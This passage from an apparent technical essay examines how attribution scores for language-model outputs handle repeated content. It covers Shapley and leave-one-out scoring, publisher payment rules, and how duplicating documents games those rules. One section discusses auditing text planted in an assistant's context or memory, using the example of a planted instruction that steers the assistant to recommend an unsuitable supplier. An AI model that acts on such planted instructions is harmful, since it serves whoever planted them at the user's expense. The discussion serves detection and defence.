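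Repeated words can also differ in what they refer to. *France or Spain or Germany or France* examines sentences that only seem repetitive. If Mary will study either philosophy, in France or Spain, or mathematics, in Germany or France, the second "France" isn't redundant, because it names a place where she might study mathematics. According to the paper, language models represent each occurrence of the word together with its relevant context. Components called induction heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of a repeated pattern, then attend selectively to these different representations.

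The study covers single words, but the same problem arises with longer units. "Keep it under 100 words" may appear once under the heading "Summary" and once under "Reply to the customer". These are two different instructions, but a program that merges units with identical wording would treat them as one.

### Limiting the requirement to unchanged outputs

Defenders of the requirement can reply that it is meant only for cases where repetition leaves the output unchanged, so the objection doesn't apply. Sengupta and colleagues build this restriction into their output-preserving protocol.

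The reply works only if "output" means the same thing in the condition as in the score. But the protocol requires only that the top answer stay the same, while the score is mainly meant to explain the whole distribution over next tokens. Sengupta and colleagues also give no measurements to support their claim that repeating a safety instruction typically doesn't change a model's behaviour.

Suppose a prompt contains a safety instruction and a request, and the model either complies with the instruction or violates it. Repeating the instruction makes compliance more likely:

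| Copies of the instruction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of compliance | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The model follows the instruction with any number of copies from one to five if the software always picks the most likely response, so this prompt passes the test for an unchanged output. When the software samples responses instead, the model violates the instruction 40% of the time with one copy and 10% of the time with five. An explanation that gives the instruction the same importance in both prompts leaves out this effect of repetition.

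If nothing else affects the response, the scoring rules give the instruction these group totals:

| Rule | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Banzhaf | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Shapley | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Constant group total | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The five copies together raise the probability of compliance by 0.70, from 0.20 to 0.90, and only the Shapley total matches this effect. The increase is 1.75 times the effect of one copy, so it is wrong to give the five copies either the same importance as one copy or five times as much.

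The condition therefore needs a tolerance for changes in probability, measured from the single-copy prompt. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between one copy and five is about 0.09 bits, but each added copy changes the distribution by less than 0.012 bits. If each prompt were compared only with the one before it, every step would pass a tolerance of 0.02 bits. A test based on the top answer can also exaggerate small changes, since a shift in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 can reverse the answer.

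Naphade measured both probabilities and answers, and the two did not agree well. The documents changed Llama-3.1-70B's probability of "yes" by only 0.0074 on average, yet 12.1% of its answers flipped. Even if the flipped answers accounted for all of that change, their probabilities would have moved by only about 0.06 on average. Either the model was nearly undecided on those questions or the two procedures measured different things, so neither can safely replace the other.

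A better condition does away with the cut-off and lets the score follow the output. If the repeated content doesn't interact with other units, its group total should change by exactly as much as repetition changes the effect of the whole prompt:

G(k) − G(1) = D(k) − D(1)

When the copies add nothing, the right-hand side is zero and the equation reduces to the requirement that the group total stay constant. In the safety example, both sides are 0.30. The Owen value with all copies in one group satisfies the equation in this example. Deleting all but one copy before scoring does not, because the total stays at 0.40. If another unit is also necessary for the response, that unit may rightly receive part of the increase.

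### Explaining the model or the world

Whether the objection matters also depends on what the scores are for. Catav and colleagues separate questions about a model from questions about the world. An engineer looking for bugs and a customer refused credit both ask about the model itself, while a scientist studying a disease and a patient whose scan may show a tumour use the model only as a tool to learn about the world. Catav and colleagues designed their axioms, which keep the score of each copy constant, for the scientist, who has reason to study every gene in a correlated group, whereas the engineer cares only about the genes that the model uses.

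Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, find the same choice in the Shapley value. Computing v(S) for a predictive model requires deciding how to fill in the inputs outside S. The observational approach uses values that usually accompany the known inputs, while the interventional approach draws values independently of those inputs.

Suppose a model computes 2x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both inputs are 1 in the case being explained and 0 on average. The interventional approach gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 0, which reflects what the model computes. The observational approach gives each input a score of 1, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. These scores reflect how the inputs are related in the data, but they give credit to x₂, which the model never uses.

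Chen and colleagues argue that either can be right, and they test each on a suitable task. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, and the predicted risk fell much more when they used the interventional ranking. This was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change that such a replacement causes. For the other task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The model used only some genes from each correlated group, while the observational scores spread credit across the group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two a source of controversy.

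Deleting or replacing part of a prompt and running the model again is an intervention, so the resulting scores reflect how the model responds to the change. Sengupta and colleagues ask what the model used, but RISE works from the observed relation between prompts and outputs, so its scores also reflect which texts tend to occur together. If two instructions always vary together in a log, RISE therefore gives both a score of zero, even if the model follows only one of them.

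The conditions on repetition suit different aims. For someone who wants to know how well the prompt supports a claim, the total score for each independent source should stay constant however the model responds to copies, because copying a report adds no evidence. An editor who must correct every page that could have caused a wrong answer needs the score for each copy to stay constant, because duplicating a page doesn't make it any less wrong. For someone who audits the model, the total score for a group of copies should follow the output and stay constant only if the output does.

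In Naphade's experiment, ten paraphrases of one document flipped at least as many answers as ten different documents did. A score for evidence should count the paraphrases as one source, but a score for the model should show that the repetition made a difference. Otherwise, an auditor could not discover that the model treats repetition as agreement.

### Separate scores for presence and repetition

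An explanation can meet both demands with two numbers. Let R be the rest of the prompt, and let k be the number of times the content appears.

Presence effect = v(R with one copy) − v(R)

Repetition effect = v(R with k copies) − v(R with one copy)

In the safety example, the presence effect is 0.40 and the repetition effect is 0.30. They add up to 0.70, the effect that set-level masking would measure. The presence effect stays the same however often the prompt repeats the instruction, as redundancy invariance requires. The repetition effect measures what is missing according to the objection. It is zero for exact copies and negative if repetition weakens the instruction's effect.

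Because position matters, the presence effect may depend on which copy stays in the prompt. A tester can keep one copy at a time and report the average and range of the effect. With five copies, this requires evaluating the model seven times: once with all copies, once with none and five times with a single copy. The tester should replace removed copies with unrelated text of the same length.

The definitions also show what the experiments measured:

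| Experiment | Comparison | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Leviathan and colleagues | Whole prompt once or twice | Repetition |
| Shaier and colleagues | Question once, three or five times | Repetition |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Statement in no feed or in five | Presence and repetition combined |
| Naphade, paraphrases | None to ten versions of one document | Both, if results are given for each number |

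Bouleimen and colleagues could add runs in which the statement appears in only one feed. Comparing these with the existing runs would show how much of Qwen's 1.01-point increase in perceived truth comes from the first appearance and how much from the other four.

The relative size of the two effects depends on the scale. In the safety example, repetition accounts for 43% of the total effect in probability, 27% in log-probability and 50% in log-odds. Reporting the three probabilities, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, avoids this ambiguity.

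Other units can hide the presence effect, just as copies hide a leave-one-out score. In the museum example, the repair notice is enough for the answer, so adding the Monday rule to the rest of the prompt has no effect. One remedy is to compute the group's Owen total twice, with one copy and with all k. The total with one copy measures presence, and the difference between the totals measures repetition. For the Monday rule, this gives 0.5 for presence and zero for repetition.

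## Dividing credit among copies: payment and planted text

When attribution scores decide who gets paid, or which text an investigator examines first, people have a reason to repeat content on purpose. The conditions on repetition concern the group total, which is the combined score of all copies of a piece of content. But a publisher cares about its owner total, the sum of the scores of all the documents it owns, and this can rise even when the group total stays constant.

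### Three rules for paying publishers

When a search engine answers a question itself, few readers visit the pages behind the answer, so publishers lose income from visits. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying publishers for the information in the answer. The unit of payment is a block, a single fact or comment that may appear in articles from many publishers. A language model breaks every article in a news collection into blocks and merges those with the same meaning. The resulting index lists who published each block and when.

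They compare three ways to divide the payment for an answer. Under the equal rule, each cited block is worth the same amount, split equally among all publishers that carried it. Under the provenance rule, the block's whole amount goes to whoever published it first. The completer rule pays publishers for what others could not supply, using the Shapley value of a game in which a set of publishers is worth 1 if together they can supply every block in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

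All three rules follow from one model of a reader who reads the publishers in some order and ignores blocks she has already seen. Once she has seen a fraction x of the answer's blocks, her satisfaction is x^α, and each publisher earns the increase it causes. With α = 1, a random order gives the equal rule and chronological order gives provenance. With a random order and α growing without bound, only a complete answer has value in the limit, which gives the completer rule. Mobius and colleagues prove that each rule is a Shapley value for a different value function, so the Shapley axioms do not determine which rule is fair.

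Suppose outlets A, B and C all report that a bridge has closed, with A first, and the answer states only this fact. B then publishes it again. The table shows the shares of A, B and C, in that order.

| Rule | One article each | B publishes twice, each article counts | B publishes twice, the index misses the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Provenance | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
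| Completer | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 1, 0 |

If the system counts publishers instead of articles, B's second article changes nothing under any rule. The last column also counts publishers, but the index treats B's new wording as a separate block and the answer cites both blocks. B is then the only supplier of one block and earns more under every rule. Under the completer rule it earns everything, because no set of outlets without B can supply both blocks. Mobius and colleagues criticize this rule for favouring publishers whose text is hard to match with anyone else's.

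The equal and completer rules agree in the first two columns because any one outlet can supply the whole answer. They differ when the answer also needs the date of reopening, which only outlet D has reported. If each outlet has one article, the equal rule pays D 1/2 and the other three 1/6 each. The completer rule pays D 3/4 and the others 1/12 each, because D completes the answer unless it comes first in the random order.

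In this case, B gains little from repetition under the completer rule, even if every article counts. B's share is 8.3% with one article, 10% with two or three, and 9.5% with four. Each extra article raises B's share of the credit for the bridge closure, but also shifts credit from the closure to D.

### How common copies are in the news

Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on 1,974 search queries from one hour in June 2026, all about the war between Iran and the United States. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each block that the answers cited. The average was 35.1 publishers for facts and 5.6 for comments.

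The 137 publishers classed as premium, mostly national newspapers, wire services and broadcasters, received 41.9% of the money under the equal rule and 49.6% under both the provenance and completer rules. Even so, switching between the provenance and completer rules would send about a third of the money to different publishers.

These differences nearly vanish if the system considers only the articles that the search engine retrieved for each answer. Within those articles, 86.2% of cited blocks had a single publisher, compared with 27.2% in the whole collection, and the premium share was almost the same under every rule. *ContextCite* and other methods that remove parts of a prompt are limited to these retrieved articles. They can show that an answer depended on one outlet's article, but not that twenty other outlets had published the same fact. That is enough to explain the model's output,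 since articles outside the prompt had no effect on it. But paying outlets according to how replaceable they are requires information from outside the prompt.

### Why lower scores per document do not deter copying

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, argue that the Shapley value "penalizes redundancy". When many documents carry the same information, each adds little and so earns little, which gives creators an incentive to write something new. They argue that simpler rules instead reward a contributor who floods a platform with similar documents.

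Copying lowers each document's Shapley value, but owners can still have an incentive to copy because their total can rise. Suppose one owner has m copies of a fact, other owners have r copies, and the answer depends only on having at least one copy. Each document's Shapley value is 1/(m + r), which falls with every new copy. The first owner's total is m/(m + r), which rises with m as long as r is above zero. If three owners have one document each, each owner gets 33% of the credit. If one of them posts five copies instead of one, each document's share falls to 14%, but that owner now gets 71% and the other two get 14% each.

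The incentive to copy is strongest for facts that many others have also published. With 22 publishers, close to the average in the news study, an owner with one document earns 4.5%, and adding a second would raise that to 8.7%. The claim does hold for an owner without competitors, whose total is already 100%. It can also hold when the answer needs another fact, as when B's share fell after the third article.

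A best-source rule has the same problem. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, have a language model split an answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. With v_ij as the support that source i gives to point j, and w_j as the point's weight, the value of a set of sources S is

U(S) = Σ_j w_j · max over i in S of v_ij.

Only the best source for each point counts, so a duplicate adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. This also makes exact Shapley values quick to compute. For one key point, each source can be drawn as a bar whose length is its support score. The sources whose bars reach a given position on the scale split the credit for that position equally.

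Suppose A's page supports a point with strength 0.4, and B's and C's pages each support it with strength 0.8. All three share credit for the first 0.4 equally, and B and C split the rest, so A gets 0.13 and the others get 0.33 each. If B adds a copy of its page, four pages share the first part and three share the second. B's two pages now get 0.47 together, while C falls to 0.23 and A to 0.10. The total credit is 0.8 in both cases. Han and colleagues' replication theorem shows that B's total can only rise as it adds more copies, and that it approaches the full 0.8.

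The best-source rule also ignores independent confirmation, and Patel and colleagues sketch a variant that rewards it. If t sources support a point equally well, the point's value grows from 1 to 1 + λ(t − 1), with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is the original rule, and the group total is constant. At λ = 1 each copy earns as much as a single source would, so the score per copy is constant. At λ = 0.5, an owner who has one of three equal sources and publishes a second copy increases their credit from 0.67 to 1.25, compared with 0.33 to 0.50 at λ = 0. Patel and colleagues warn that the variant is misleading when the sources are copies or syndicated versions of one report, and suggest removing duplicates or capping the reward.

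### Counting owners instead of documents

Merging similar documents before scoring does not remove the incentive either. Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce computation by grouping documents with similar meaning, computing a Shapley value for each group and dividing it equally among the group's documents. As with the Owen value, adding exact copies does not change the group's total. But an owner with five of the seven documents in a group still gets five sevenths of the group's credit.

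The incentive disappears if the players in the game are owners, each bringing all of its documents. A second copy then adds nothing to what any set of owners can supply, so every payment stays the same. Mobius and colleagues treat publishers as the players in this way. They found that counting every article separately would send 5.57% of the money to different publishers, which they describe as a subsidy for volume. A footnote gives the difference as 0.14%, but both the results section and the appendix support the larger figure.

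But owners can be hard to identify. Mobius and colleagues treat each web domain as a publisher, and 16 outlet names in their data had two or more domains, such as separate country editions. They point out that counting these domains separately splits an outlet's credit and makes payments look less concentrated than they are. Under the equal rule, it also increases what the outlet earns whenever two of its domains carry the same fact. Their claim that duplication has no effect once blocks are merged therefore holds for the total paid for a fact, but not always for an owner's share.

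Retrieval gives owners another reason to duplicate their documents. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's tests on Amazon product reviews, the system retrieves eight reviews for each query, and all other reviews get zero credit. A copy that takes one of the eight places can displace a competitor's review. Ye and Yoganarasimhan consider manipulation difficult because platforms keep their retrieval systems secret. Secrecy makes success less predictable, but an owner can still post a page twice without knowing the ranking formula. An index of the whole collection is less vulnerable because it can credit a publisher for a cited fact even if the search engine did not retrieve the publisher's article.

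Product reviews also show why a platform should not penalize every kind of redundancy. If twenty buyers independently report that a battery fails after a month, each review has a low Shapley value, even though their agreement makes the complaint credible. Counting owners removes the reward for one person who posts twenty times, but it doesn't give credit for agreement among twenty people. For that, the value function must rise with the number of independent sources, as in the variant with λ.

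### Crediting the oldest source

Under the provenance rule, a later copy earns nothing, whoever publishes it. This removes the incentive to copy without requiring anyone to identify owners. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) recommend the same preference for older sources when choosing which of many matching sources to show a user. They argue that people would otherwise have an incentive to create multiple copies to gain credit. They propose to consider only relatively rare content, then prefer the oldest source, then the one whose context is most similar to the output, and to choose at random only as a last resort.

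The provenance rule therefore depends on reliable dates. Of the 7,553 web pages in the news study, 966 had no publication time and another 3,043 had a time of exactly midnight, which suggests that only the date was known. One specialized information site rose from 95th place under the equal rule to 4th under provenance. Mobius and colleagues do not believe that it reported the facts first, and suspect that it rose because its recorded times sort early. When dates tie and a random draw decides, extra copies become valuable again, because each one adds another chance of being drawn.

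The first reporter to publish a story may also not have been the first to find it out. Two reporters may work on the same story independently and publish an hour apart, or one may copy the other within a minute. The index records both cases the same way, and the second reporter gets nothing in either. In the news study, 34.6% of the publishers that had carried at least one cited block would have received no payment under provenance. Mobius and colleagues see this as a participation problem, because publishers who earn nothing have no reason to join the scheme.

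### Planted text in an audit

None of these payment rules depends on whether a block is true. An auditor who suspects that someone planted text in a model's context has a different task, which is to find that text and determine whether it caused the output.

Sengupta and colleagues argue that naive scores fail here because repetition makes planted text look legitimate. In their extension of the café story, someone writes down person C's wrong directions, which later reappear as an entry in a memory. An auditor might conclude that these directions were part of the reasoning, or were safe to follow, just because the explanation gave them weight.

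In that story the wrong directions had no effect, since the walker turned left. Scores based on removing text handle this case well, because ineffective text scores zero no matter how many copies there are. Attention scores do not, because they can grow with every copy. So the argument is sound against attention scores, but not against naive scores in general.

If the planted text caused the output, it should get a high score, because the score measures influence, not trustworthiness. A high score also helps the auditor decide where to look. The danger is a score that is too low. Suppose an assistant recommends an unsuitable supplier. Without any relevant text, the probability of this recommendation is 0.05. The user's request adds 0.20, and a planted instruction adds 0.65 if at least one copy is present. The context contains five copies, each in a separate unit.

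| Score | Each planted copy | Sum over the copies | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 0.65 | 3.25 | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Shapley | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The standalone score is the only one that inflates the total and the only one that ranks the planted copies above the request. Leave-one-out makes the request appear to be the only cause. RISE does the same, because exact duplicates score zero by Sengupta and colleagues' corollary. For an auditor, these two methods are worse than an inflated score, because they remove the planted text from the explanation entirely instead of exaggerating its importance.

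Auditors therefore need scores for groups of copies. Removing all five copies lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.25, a full effect of 0.65. The group score in the paper's appendix serves the same purpose for RISE. Both methods require the auditor to know which units to group.

To find candidates, the auditor can look for units with a high standalone score but a leave-one-out score of zero, like the planted copies in the example. This comparison doesn't depend on wording, so it can also find restatements, though it misses text that affects the output only in combination with other units. Sengupta and colleagues suggest using RISE to detect redundant entries in an agent's memory, but this also requires a standalone score, because irrelevant entries score zero under RISE too.

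An auditor uses dates differently from a payment scheme. If an agent reads a web page and saves its content to memory, the oldest copy shows how the text entered the system. But crediting only that copy would be a mistake, because the memory entries would still influence later outputs if someone removed the page.

### Measuring whether a method finds every copy

A test of a tracing tool such as *TracLLM* should report accuracy separately for each number of planted passages, because the difficulty changes with that number. In the supplier example, leave-one-out ranks a single planted copy first, with a score of 0.65, but with two or more copies it cannot distinguish them from irrelevant text. The Shapley value ranks up to three copies above the request. With four, each copy scores 0.16, below the request's 0.20. An average over prompts that mostly contain one planted passage would hide both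 failures.

The number of passages the investigator reads also limits a method's recall and precision. If the investigator always reads the top three, even a perfect method finds only three of five planted passages, a recall of 60%. When only one passage is planted, its precision is just 33%, because two of the three passages it selects are not planted.

Patel and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by selecting as many sources as human annotators had marked relevant. They compare the selected and marked sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either. On MuSiQUE, a dataset of questions that require combining facts, their method reached 0.88 while using 5.4% as many tokens as an exact Shapley calculation. This is a fair way to compare rankings, but an auditor does not know in advance how many passages to look for. The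 evaluation also measures how well the method finds relevant sources for ordinary questions, not repeated planted text.

Recall can also overstate how much a tool has achieved. A tool that finds four of the five copies in the supplier example has a recall of 80%, but deleting those four leaves the probability of the recommendation at 0.90, because the fifth copy is enough to keep it there. A test should therefore delete the passages that the tool selects, run the model again and report how often the output changes.
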